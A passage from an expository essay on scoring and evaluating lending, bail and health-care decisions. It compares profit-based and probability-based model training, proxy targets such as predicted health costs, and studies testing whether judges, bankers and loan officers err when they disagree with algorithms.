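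AUC can be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know how serious each kind of error is. *U-Trustworthy Models* (2024) compared three kinds of model on data about home ownership. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the model with the highest AUC gave better results than a model that scored higher on accuracy or the Brier measure. But a company that knows its costs may do better to choose a model by expected profit. *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction* (2017), which is about predicting which customers will leave, cites earlier work in which choosing by AUC led to lower profits.

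### A scoring rule built from the lender's profit

Lieli and White tested the difference on the loan records of 1,000 customers of a German bank in the early 1980s, 300 of whom had defaulted. The loans ranged from about 250 to 18,000 Deutschmarks (DM). They calculated a separate cutoff for each loan from what the lender would gain if it was repaid and lose if the borrower defaulted, compared with putting the money in a government bond.

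Lieli and White compared three rules. The first two used the same logistic regression, which estimates the probability of repayment by finding the weights that make the recorded repayments and defaults most likely. One applied the same cutoff to every loan, and the other used a separate cutoff for each loan. The third rule also used separate cutoffs, but they chose its weights to maximise the lender's profit on past loans. They trained each rule on 600 customers, tested it on the other 400, and repeated this with 250 random splits. The table shows the average results on the test customers. The share of correct decisions is calculated from the approval and repayment rates they reported.

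| Rule | Approved | Correct decisions | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, one cutoff | 44.7% | 63.6% | −4.30 DM |
| Standard training, separate cutoffs | 44.5% | 62.9% | 9.41 DM |
| Training on profit, separate cutoffs | 45.4% | 62.5% | 16.12 DM |

Ranking the rules by accuracy gives the reverse of ranking them by profit. The differences in accuracy are small, but approving everybody would have been 70% accurate, which is higher than any of the three. The first two rules have the same AUC because they use the same model, yet one loses money and the other makes a profit.

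The third rule does better because a lender needs to know only which side of the cutoff a borrower is on. If the cutoff is a 78% chance of repayment, it makes no difference whether the model gives a very safe borrower 95% or 99%, but standard training still penalizes the model for getting that number wrong. When the formula is too simple to fit every borrower, as a weighted sum of a few facts usually is, standard training may accept errors near the cutoff to fit other borrowers better. Training on profit accepts errors far from the cutoff to reduce errors near it.

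About two-thirds of the total improvement, 13.71 DM out of 20.42, came from changing the cutoffs, which the bank could do without retraining. Training on profit added the remaining 6.71 DM. It had added 31.61 DM on the customers used for training, so nearly four-fifths of its apparent advantage disappeared on new customers. The method is prone to this because it learns mostly from borrowers near the cutoff, and there may be few of them among only 600 customers.

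Lieli and White present the exercise as an illustration. The data didn't include interest rates, so they assumed a rate 10 percentage points above that of a government bond. They also assumed the bank would recover between 50% and 95% of a defaulted loan, depending on its size. Since the records cover only people who got loans, the results provide little evidence about new applicants.

### Weights during training or afterwards?

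A programmer who knows that a default costs more than a lost customer can build that difference into the loss function. If a repaid loan earns 1,500 and a default loses 5,000, the loss function would penalise errors on defaulters 3.3 times as heavily as errors on borrowers who repay. Alternatively, the programmer can train the model without this weighting to estimate each applicant's probability of default, then reject applicants above the 23.1% cutoff.

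If the model learned everything there was to learn, the choice wouldn't matter. A model trained on a weighted loss reports an inflated probability. When the true probability is *q*, it reports

*w*₁*q* / (*w*₁*q* + *w*₀(1 − *q*))

where *w*₁ is the weight on defaults and *w*₀ the weight on repaid loans. With weights of 5,000 and 1,500, a firm with a true risk of 23.1% gets a reported risk of exactly 50%. A bank that refuses everyone above 50% on the inflated scale therefore makes the same decisions as one that refuses everyone above 23.1% on the true scale.

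In practice, the model can learn different things under the two methods. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained neural networks to find diseases such as pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one version with a loss function that gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class, and another without weights, adjusting its predictions afterwards with a formula like the one above. They judged both by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the model trained on it, but the model trained without weights had a 7% lower loss.

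They ran seven such comparisons, two of them with photographs of everyday objects, and adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss on average in all seven. The final classifications improved less, with gains in five comparisons and ties in two. But models trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse than those trained with weights.

Their explanation is that heavy weights reduce how much the loss falls when the model learns fine distinctions. With weights of 99 to 1, the model's output is 97.7% for a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia and 99.3% for one with a 60% chance. Learning to tell these patients apart barely changes the output, so it barely reduces the loss. A bank's weights would be much milder. At 3.3 to 1, true risks of 30% and 60% become 59% and 83%, which are still far apart, so the difference between the methods would probably be smaller for the bank. Autor and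 colleagues cite earlier work on models with two classes, which found that accounting for how bad each error is mattered more in the decision than in the training.

### When the weights can wait

Gans's argument for leaving the weights out of training starts from how widely a model's probabilities are spread. A model that assigns every firm the average risk is useless because it gives the bank no reason to treat one firm differently from another. If another model has the same average but spreads the firms' probabilities further apart, and those probabilities are still correct, the bank can do at least as well with it whatever the bank's aims, because it can ignore the extra detail.

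Telling firms apart takes data and computing power, and programmers usually add penalties for complexity, so training stops when further detail would reduce the loss by too little to justify it. If weighting makes detail less valuable in training, the model learns less of it and its probabilities move closer to the average, which no later adjustment can undo.

Suppose training without weights separates a bank's applicants into two equal groups, with default risks of 10% and 30%. At a cutoff of 23.1%, the bank funds only the lower-risk group and earns an average of 425 per applicant. If weighted training separates them only into groups with risks of 18% and 22%, the bank funds everyone and earns an average of 200.

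Gans's proof has two main conditions. Weighting must make extra detail less valuable in training, and the two resulting models must be rankable by how informative they are. The ranking can fail if, for example, one model is better at separating safe firms and the other at separating risky ones.

For the usual weighted loss, Gans shows that the first condition holds only if neither weight is above 1, which common ways of setting the weights violate. If this bank set its weights to average 1, they would be 1.54 for defaults and 0.46 for repaid loans. Gans's formula then implies that weighting makes detail *more* valuable for firms below the 23.1% cutoff, which are nearly all the firms at a bank where 1% of loans default. So the theorem doesn't show that this bank would be wrong to use weights in training, though using them could still be a mistake.

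Weighted training can still suit people who find probabilities hard to use, if the effort they save is worth more than the information they lose. But Gans points out that a designer could often save them the same effort by training without weights and showing them a few risk categories or a recommendation. If a bank's software applies the cutoff, staff don't have to interpret the probabilities.

### The case for training on decisions

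When defaults are weighted more heavily, the model is still trained to predict well for everyone. A more radical method trains it on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) observe that the usual loss function does not depend on the decision problem, and propose loss functions based on how much worse the chosen decision is than the best one.

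In the six-firm example, suppose one model estimates firm F's risk at 30% when it is really 20%, and another estimates firm C's at 13% when it is really 5%. Squared error penalizes the mistake about F more. But the bank would not fund F either way, so that mistake costs it nothing. The mistake about C makes the bank fund B instead of C, which costs it 420 in expected profit. A model trained on decisions would learn to avoid the mistake about C, even if that meant making the one about F.

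The review *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019) reports that this method led to better decisions than the usual one in problems such as finding the shortest route and selecting investments. The method is harder to carry out, however, and *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2019) notes that finding the model with the lowest decision loss may be computationally intractable even for linear models.

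This is the best reply to Gans, because his argument concerns how much a model learns, while the German loans show what can go wrong when a model has the wrong functional form. A formula that can't fit every borrower will make errors, and the lender would prefer them to fall where no decision depends on them. The reply is weaker for a flexible model such as a random forest, which can fit one group of borrowers with less loss of accuracy on another.

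Training on profit also depends on the bank's aims staying the same. If the bank cuts its interest rates, or starts to care more about long-run profit than this year's, its cutoffs move. A model trained to be right near the old cutoffs may be badly wrong near the new ones, whereas a model that predicts probabilities well needs only a new cutoff. For a bank with plenty of data and a flexible model, training on probabilities seems the better default. A bank that has to use a simple scorecard has more reason to try training on profit, as long as it checks the profit on loans that weren't used to train the model.

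### Predicting the wrong thing

All these methods take the recorded outcome as given. For a lender, that is usually whether the borrower defaulted, which is only a proxy for whether the loan made money. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) compares default with profit on loans that individuals fund through a website. Some loans that defaulted earned a higher annual return than some that didn't. A model that predicts default would steer investors away from those profitable defaults, and a single figure for *b* would treat every default as equally costly.

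A 2019 study of American health care by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues shows how much the choice of target can affect patients. Health systems were using a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a convenient target because insurers already record it, and it seemed reasonable because sicker patients generally cost more.

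But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores. Among patients who scored just high enough to be put forward for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

The algorithm worked well when judged by its cost predictions, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Making those predictions more accurate would not have helped the sicker patients it passed over.

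Obermeyer and colleagues then trained models on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. An insurer that wanted only to find its most expensive patients could defend predicting costs, but the programme was supposed to help those with the greatest health needs. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for those needs. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so people who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are.

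## When people and algorithm disagree, who is mistaken?

Suppose a nurse ignored the health system's algorithm and offered extra help to a very ill patient whose predicted costs were low. Anyone checking decisions against the cost predictions would count this as a mistake, even though the nurse was doing what the programme was for. The nurse and the algorithm would disagree because of an omitted goal, an aim that the person pursues but the algorithm's criterion leaves out.

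A person may also disagree with an algorithm because they have private information, or because they are mistaken. The reason matters because the remedies conflict. A bank should overrule a manager who has misjudged a firm's risk, but defer to one who knows something that isn't in the data. If the manager is serving a goal that the algorithm's criterion leaves out, the bank needs to change either the criterion or its instructions to staff. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same decision.

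Harding and Vasconcelos criticized researchers for assuming bias, and they see the same habit in older economic studies. Those studies compared engineers' estimates for tasks such as environmental clean-ups with what policymakers did, and attributed the difference to bias or even discrimination. Harding and Vasconcelos question whether anyone can call people biased "in the absence of a welfare function we all agree to".

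Taken literally, that would excuse almost any decision. When one set of loans does worse than another on every goal, people can call choosing it a mistake without agreeing on how to weight the goals. But they need a complete list of goals, which a record of past decisions doesn't contain.

### Why fund A and refuse D?

In the six-firm example, the managers funded A, C and F. Suppose the bank's stated goals are profit and support for minority-owned firms, and F is the only minority-owned firm of the six. The social goal could then explain why the managers funded F, but not why they preferred A, with an expected profit of 194, to D, with 980.

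The managers may have made an error, for instance by looking at each firm's chance of default and forgetting how much the bank would earn if the firm repaid. Or they may have had private information, for instance that D was about to lose its biggest customer. D would be a worse loan than A if its true risk of default was above 20.1%.

They may also have had an unstated goal. If the bank judges managers by how much risk they take on, they might dread a default more than the bank's loss of 5,000 justifies. If each default did the equivalent of another 13,200 in damage to their careers, they would slightly prefer A to D. If they also valued helping F at 2,400, the best three loans for them would be A, C and F.

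So two invented numbers are enough to make a poor set of loans look perfect, and no one could disprove those numbers from the loan files. A researcher with enough freedom to invent goals can justify any decision, so finding errors requires ruling some goals out.

### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests whether any preferences and private information, within stated limits, could justify a person's decisions. If none could, the person is making what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes.

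A judge deciding on bail can make a mistake by releasing someone who then misses court or by jailing someone who would have come. The researcher doesn't need to know how bad each mistake is, because in any case a judge who estimates risks accurately will release defendants whose chance of missing court is below some cutoff and jail those above it. The judge may use private information to estimate each defendant's chance.

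It follows that any group of released defendants should miss court at a rate no higher than the cutoff, and any group of jailed defendants would have missed court at a rate no lower than the cutoff. If a released group has a higher rate than a jailed group could possibly have had, the judge has ranked them the wrong way round. In symbols, the judge passes if

max *μ*₁(*x*₀, *x*₁) ≤ min *μ̄*₀(*x*₀, *x*₁)

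Here *x*₀ is the recorded facts that may affect the judge's preferences, such as a defendant's age, and *x*₁ is the recorded facts that may affect only the judge's estimate of risk. *μ*₁ is the share of released defendants who missed court, and *μ̄*₀ is the highest possible share of jailed defendants who would have missed court if released. The maximum and minimum are taken over all values of *x*₁ with *x*₀ fixed. Rambachan proves that some pair of costs, accurate beliefs and some private information can explain the judge's decisions if and only if the inequality holds for every *x*₀.

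The test can detect a judge's mistakes only if the researcher makes two kinds of assumption. The first is that some recorded facts don't affect the judge's preferences. If every fact could affect them, the judge could have a different cutoff for every kind of defendant, and no two kinds would be comparable. The second is a limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been. Without one, the judge's private information could have been perfect, and everyone in jail might have been certain to miss court if released.

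A bank could use the same test. Suppose each firm in the example stands for a large group of similar firms. D firms and F firms would both earn the bank 1,500 if they repaid, so a manager who cares only about profit should apply the same cutoff to both. One manager funds the F firms, 20% of which default, and refuses all the D firms. Another manager, who receives similar applications, funds 90% of the D firms, and 8% of those default. Those defaults amount to 7.2% of all D firms, so even if the remaining 10% would all have defaulted, the total would be at most 17.2%. The first manager therefore funded a riskier group than the one they refused, which no private information could justify.

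If the second manager had funded only 80% of the D firms, the limit would be 26.4%, and the first manager would pass. The first manager would also pass if the bank allowed ownership to affect preferences, because F firms are minority-owned and D firms aren't. The test can't compare A and D, because they would earn the bank different amounts and the manager may have a different cutoff for each. Calling the choice between them a mistake requires a stronger assumption, such as that the manager should maximise profit.

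### What the test found in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, using the same records as the bail study. Together they handled 243,118 cases, at least 5,000 each. A model trained on other judges' cases sorted each judge's defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. New York assigns judges more or less at random, so the decisions of lenient judges can be used to narrow the range of how often the jailed defendants could have missed court, as the second manager's loans did for the D firms.

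The table shows how many of the 25 judges failed. Even if none of them had made mistakes, about one might fail by chance at the usual 5% level, so the last column is corrected to keep the chance of wrongly failing even one judge at 5%.

| Facts allowed to affect preferences | Failed, each judge tested alone | Failed after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
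| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

Rambachan's headline finding that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the lowest figure, five judges out of 25. (The last row has the most failures, even though allowing more facts should make the test easier to pass. This is presumably because Rambachan forms new risk groups for each version.) Even prejudice against defendants of a particular race and age could not explain the decisions of the judges who failed. The 20% is a minimum, and passing doesn't prove a judge's skill, because judges pass if any permitted combination of preferences and private information would justify their decisions, whether or not it is the true one.

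The judges who failed underreacted to risk, behaving as if the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants were more alike than they are. The clearest errors all involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest groups, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge passed in the middle of the range of risk.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, estimated how widespread mistakes were among judges who failed when tested individually, allowing the defendant's race and age to affect the judge's preferences. For the median judge in this group, they would have to exclude groups of defendants containing about 31% of the cases before the judge's remaining decisions could be justified. They also repeated the test with other definitions of the outcome. At least 64% of the 25 judges failed when either a missed court date or a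 new arrest counted as misconduct, and at least 20% failed when missed court dates, non-violent crimes and violent crimes were separate outcomes.

A failure can still mean that the researcher excluded the wrong facts. Suppose judges are reluctant to jail people who care for young children, and such people miss court more often because they can't find a babysitter. If the records don't mention family circumstances, the judges will appear to release risky defendants by mistake when they are knowingly sparing families. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and describe their result as a joint test of one claim about the judges' predictions and another about their preferences.

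The test still requires weaker assumptions than the bail study did. Rambachan argues that because the bail study pooled all the judges' decisions, it could identify mistakes only by assuming that judges share the same preferences and private information, and that their preferences don't vary with the defendant's characteristics. Testing one judge at a time avoids these assumptions.

It also helps show where an algorithm would be useful. Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who failed, and compared the lowest plausible level of welfare under each arrangement, counting both missed court dates and unnecessary detention. However much weight unnecessary detention received, replacing the judges only for the safest and riskiest defendants did at least as well as keeping them for every case, and sometimes 20% better. Replacing them for every defendant was up to 25% worse at some weights. These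 judges may have had useful private information about the defendants in the middle. Finding that a person makes mistakes therefore isn't enough to justify giving all of their decisions to an algorithm.

### Did the judges have other goals?

New York law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court, but they might also have worried about violence or the racial make-up of the jail. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether their algorithm's gains came at the expense of such goals.

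They found that the algorithm would also reduce other crimes. At the judges' own release rate, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would cut new arrests by 11.1%, arrests for violent crime by 15%, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. These reductions are smaller than the one in missed court dates, but since every outcome improves, a judge who cared about all of them would prefer the algorithm's ranking however much weight each received. An algorithm trained to predict murder, rape and robbery would cut arrests for those crimes by 57.3% and still do better than the judges on missed court dates.

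The results for race were less clear at first. Under the judges, 88.9% of the people in jail were minorities. Under the algorithm, which was not given defendants' race, the figure would be 90.1%, with a slightly larger share of Black defendants and a slightly smaller share of Hispanic ones. When Kleinberg and colleagues required the algorithm to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept nearly all of its reduction in missed court dates. Under stricter limits, it could reduce the minority share of the jail population and still do better than the judges.

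Judges might also have faced a constraint that the algorithm ignored. For example, a judge may release a risky defendant because the jail is full that week. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore made the algorithm match the city's release rate in each three-month period, and the results hardly changed.

Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they looked for indirect evidence that judges had other goals. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia covering 1,920 cases, eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did, and they released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already pursuing their goals well, including goals not recorded in the data, would have ignored the guidelines.

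This is the weakest of their checks, because a recommendation can change a decision's consequences for the judge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions that judges made with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who follows a guideline may therefore be avoiding blame, which is itself an omitted goal, rather than correcting a poor prediction.

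The checks on crime and race are much stronger, because they show that adding those goals wouldn't reverse the comparison, but they can't show this for goals that nobody recorded. A commercial bank is in a worse position than the researchers were, since no law limits its managers to a single consideration and they could have more goals.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Comparing people with an algorithm they never saw doesn't show what happens when they see its advice and reject it, as they often do. Harding and Vasconcelos cite a study at a large bank in which most managers kept their beliefs about loans after seeing an algorithm's predictions.

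Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

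A judge might overrule the algorithm only because they prefer to release more people. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. A judge who ranked defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm, but used a higher cutoff, would then have exactly the same rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) as the algorithm. Any difference in misconduct must come from ranking defendants differently.

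On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random when to overrule the algorithm.

These figures depend on an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. To get it, the researchers extended the line of misconduct against release rates to a release rate of 100%. Without that step, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Judges released 83% of defendants overall, so the line doesn't have to extend far, and the researchers got similar results with several ways of drawing it.

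The better judges seem to have used private information well. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. But they did better than a model trained to predict their own decisions from those facts, while the other judges did worse than a model trained the same way on their decisions. In lens model terms, the better judges' departures from a formula contained more information than noise.

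The less successful judges reacted more strongly to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, without any detectable reduction in misconduct. They gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

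A court would struggle to let only the best 10% of judges overrule the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. The better judges were similar to the rest in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which is hardly enough to decide whose judgement to trust.

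Angelova and colleagues' 90% is far above Rambachan's 20%, but this city's judges were not necessarily worse than New York's. Rambachan counts a judge as mistaken only if no permitted preferences or private information could justify the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues assume that judges have the goal the law gives them, to avoid misconduct at whatever release rate they choose, and count any shortfall as a mistake. They tested this assumption with different types of misconduct and groups of defendants, and the results were similar.

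Judges may still have goals that those tests don't measure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. If the judges had become better at judging risk, the change would presumably have lasted, so it looks like an attempt to avoid bad publicity.

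Even if judges care about such things, they still fall short of the standard the law sets for them. A bank can say that its managers fall short only if it has told them what to aim for. Angelova and colleagues note that their method is hard to apply where people may legitimately pursue several goals, as in college admissions. Lending decisions have the same problem.

### Lenders with a slider

In *Rise of the Machines*, people and an algorithm underwrote separate loans. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) instead tested whether lenders do better when they have more freedom to adjust an algorithm's recommendation. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. A credit-information company's model gave them a risk score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the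 recommended limit using their own knowledge.

All the lenders could already depart from the recommendations to some extent. Those with the slider increased their departures by 18% more than the others did. They raised limits for some customers and lowered them for others, without lending more overall. Payment behaviour and credit scores then improved more among their customers than among the other lenders' customers.

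The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference. This is what one would expect if the lenders had useful private information that let them improve on the model only where it had little data.

Where several lenders competed for the same customers, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their future sales orders also increased more. Anyone judging them by credit risk alone would conclude that their discretion had done harm. Costello and colleagues suggest that the lenders knowingly accepted more risk to win business, a goal that the model's score leaves out. They offer this as preliminary evidence because they couldn't observe the lenders' incentives. They also didn't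 observe the lenders for long enough to show whether the extra sales were worth the extra risk.

The experiment shows why an average effect can mislead. Lenders used the same slider to add private information about some customers and to pursue another goal with others. If a bank removed its managers' discretion to stop them pursuing that other goal, it would also lose their private information.

### Did the loan officers beat the AI?

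At a lending company in Zhejiang, China, staff made all the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them all from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought its loan officers back to make the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. It wanted to reach customers for whom soft information might matter more, and it also had to respond to a government cap on interest rates.

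*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 of the small-business loans the company approved in 2024. For each loan, it compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the AI's terms.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
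| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' terms earned about 8.6% more per loan than the AI's and did better on 57% of the loans. But the officers approved loans that were 27% larger. Dividing the average profit by the average amount gives roughly 8.1 yuan per 100 lent on the officers' terms and 9.5 on the AI's. The officers' terms were better if the company had plenty of money to lend, but if it was short of money, it might have earned more by making more, smaller loans on the AI's terms. So even when the only goal is profit, whether the officers did better depends on whether the company measures profit per loan or per yuan lent.

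The estimate for the AI also assumes that each borrower would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms. That is doubtful, because the AI's higher interest rate and shorter term would have made repayment harder, while its smaller loans would have made it easier. The error could therefore favour either side. The data also cover only approved loans, so the comparison leaves out any profit lost when the officers refused good customers whom the AI would have accepted.

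Chen and colleagues measured the officers' gain or loss as a percentage of the loan. It averaged 0.21% but varied widely. Officers did 0.46 percentage points better when their comments mentioned support from the borrower's family, such as a son willing to help pay the interest. They did 0.44 points better when they had looked into an oddity in the borrower's finances. One officer found that a rise in debt came from renovating the family home.

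Hometown ties between officer and borrower lowered the result by 1.00 point, more than the average gain. Pressure to meet targets also lowered it, by 0.70 points. The company had put up a large screen in the meeting room that showed each officer's approvals in real time. Officers who lagged behind their colleagues added less value or lost money.

Some of these findings are more secure than others. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the assumption that borrowers would have drawn the same amount whatever their credit limit. The benefit of investigating oddities remained statistically significant, but the benefit of family support did not. When they analysed actual profits, the effect of hometown ties disappeared. The harm from falling behind on approvals appeared in every version of the analysis.

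A change in the company's rules helps distinguish bad judgement from a private goal. In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on their loans' default rates as well as on how many loans they approved. This would give an officer who was doing favours for people from home a reason to stop, but one who sincerely overestimated them would find it harder to change. The loss associated with hometown ties fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, no longer distinguishable from zero. That suggests favouritism more than misjudgement, although other things may have changed during the year.

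Under the new rules, the loss associated with falling behind on approvals still grew, from 0.60 points to 0.94. Officers also began to do worse during the busiest hours of the day, when they had previously done no worse than at other times. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses at busy times to mental fatigue, which evidently wasn't reduced by paying officers to care more about defaults.

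## What banks want besides few defaults

Some loan officers at the lending company in Zhejiang made different decisions once the company evaluated them on defaults as well as approvals. Records of past lending therefore depend partly on which of the lender's goals its staff had reason to pursue. A bank usually has several goals, and it measures them in different ways and over different periods.

| Goal | Typical measure | Period | Possible conflict |
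|---|---|---|---|
| Low losses | Share of the money lent that borrowers never repay | Life of the loan | Profit, because the safest loans may earn the least |
| Profit | Yearly return on the money lent | Life of the loan or of the customer relationship | Social aims, and the borrower's own interests |
| Growth | New lending compared with a year earlier | A quarter | Low losses, which appear later |
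| Lasting customers | Repeat borrowing | One to several years | Few early defaults |
| Low capital requirements | Capital the rules demand for each loan | Each reporting date | Profit from risky loans |
| Legal compliance | Whether each loan meets the rules | The day of the loan, and later if someone sues | Growth |
| Social aims | Number or share of loans going to a group | A year or longer | Low losses, if the group looks risky on paper |

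A lender that wants low losses has to consider when borrowers default as well as whether they do. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied an American online lender that measures the risk of a personal loan by its cumulative loss rate, the share of the money lent that it expects never to get back:

(1 / *P*₀) × Σ *f*(*t*)·(*P*ₜ − *R*ₜ)

*P*₀ is the amount lent, *f*(*t*) is the chance of default in period *t*, *P*ₜ is the amount still owed then, and *R*ₜ is what the lender expects to recover. Suppose someone who borrows 10,000 has a 4% chance of defaulting while owing 8,000 and a 3% chance of defaulting while owing 4,000. If the lender expects to recover nothing, the cumulative loss rate is 4.4%.

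Coots and colleagues measured the lender's profit by its internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the borrower's payments are worth what the lender paid out. For example, a loan of 1,000 that brings back 1,100 a year later has a return of 10%. The lender gave them a curve showing the return it aims for at each level of expected loss. The curve slopes upwards, so the lender will accept a riskier borrower if it expects to earn more. Few of the managers and judges in the earlier studies had a written statement like this of how they trade one goal against another.

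Lenders often report quarterly growth in lending. According to PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations*, the online lender Enova reported fourth-quarter lending of $2.3 billion, 32% more than a year earlier, with small-business lending up 48%. A lender that judges itself by figures like these counts a loan as a success as soon as it is made, before the borrower has had time to default.

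Lasting relationships matter because a bank knows little about a new customer. In the United States, credit cards for people with credit scores below 600 start with an average limit of $700, as Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026) report in *More Credit, More Debt*. Five years later the average is $2,700. The banks lend a little, watch what the customer does, and then lend more to some. A bank that judged these accounts by their first few months would miss much of the reason for opening them.

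Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Harding and Vasconcelos note that banks' wide use of internal risk models is largely due to Basel II, a set of international recommendations from 2004 that covers how much capital banks need. Riskier loans generally require more capital, so a bank that is short of it may turn down a risky loan that would have been profitable. Such a bank also has an incentive to rate its borrowers as safer than they are, which is presumably one reason supervisors insist on approving the models.

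If debt payments take up less than 43% of a borrower's income, American mortgage lenders get legal protection against claims that the borrower could never have afforded the loan. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, looked at more than 30 million applications and found that this threshold made little difference, but that the refusal rate jumped by 15 to 17 percentage points at 50%. A model that copied these decisions would learn the 50% limit, whatever the reason for it.

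A lender's social aims can conflict with caution. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) reports that American lenders made about 1.08 million home-purchase loans to people with credit scores of 601 to 660 in 2000, but only 293,000 in 2025. It also cites research suggesting that the mortgage market is less risky now than in the mid-1990s. A lender that wanted only low losses would welcome both changes, but one that wanted to help people of modest means buy homes would not welcome the fall in lending. Part of that fall may have occurred because fewer people in that range applied.

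### A lender that paid for the short run

Goals that conflict over a few months may agree over a few years, but staff may have good reason to care only about the short term. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a British lender where this happened. The lender made small loans to people with poor credit, at interest rates averaging about 600% a year. The average first loan was just under £300, and most loans lasted less than six months. After a month, customers in good standing could "top up" by borrowing back to the original amount. Most of the lender's profit came from top-ups and further borrowing over the next year or two. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

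In the lender's 24 branches, employees called loan examiners interviewed first-time applicants and decided on the spot. They decided only whether to lend, and the lender set the amount and the interest rate. Examiners earned a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number in default within the first few months. Their pay didn't depend on long-run profit. Examiner turnover was 62% every six months, so many would have left before the lender could work out how profitable their customers were.

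Each branch assigned new applicants by blind rotation among the examiners working that day, so lenient and strict examiners saw similar people. For foreign-born applicants, the rotation included only examiners of the same background. The data cover 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners from 2012 to 2014.

### The last applicants to get a loan

Dobbie and colleagues tested for bias using an idea from the economist Gary Becker. An examiner who cares only about profit should lend to every applicant whose loan is expected to earn more than some cutoff, whatever group the applicant belongs to. The least promising borrowers the examiner accepts from each group should then be equally profitable. If the least promising immigrants accepted earn the lender more than the least promising native-born borrowers accepted, the examiner has set a higher cutoff for immigrants. Comparing average profits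 can't show this, because one group may contain more highly profitable borrowers even when the cutoff is the same.

The rotation makes it possible to find these marginal borrowers. Suppose a lenient examiner lends to 70 out of 100 applicants and a strict one to 60 out of 100 similar applicants. If the lenient examiner's customers earn the lender £2,000 more in total, the ten extra borrowers earned it an average of £200 each. (This assumes that the lenient examiner would also have accepted everyone the strict one did.)

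The table shows the estimates for each group, taking nationality, age and gender one at a time.

| Marginal borrowers | Long-run profit per borrower | Default on the first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Native-born | £197 | 45.3% |
| Immigrant | £767 | 42.8% |
| Younger | £340 | 49.5% |
| Older | £688 | 35.1% |
| Men | £171 | 51.4% |
| Women | £161 | 43.1% |

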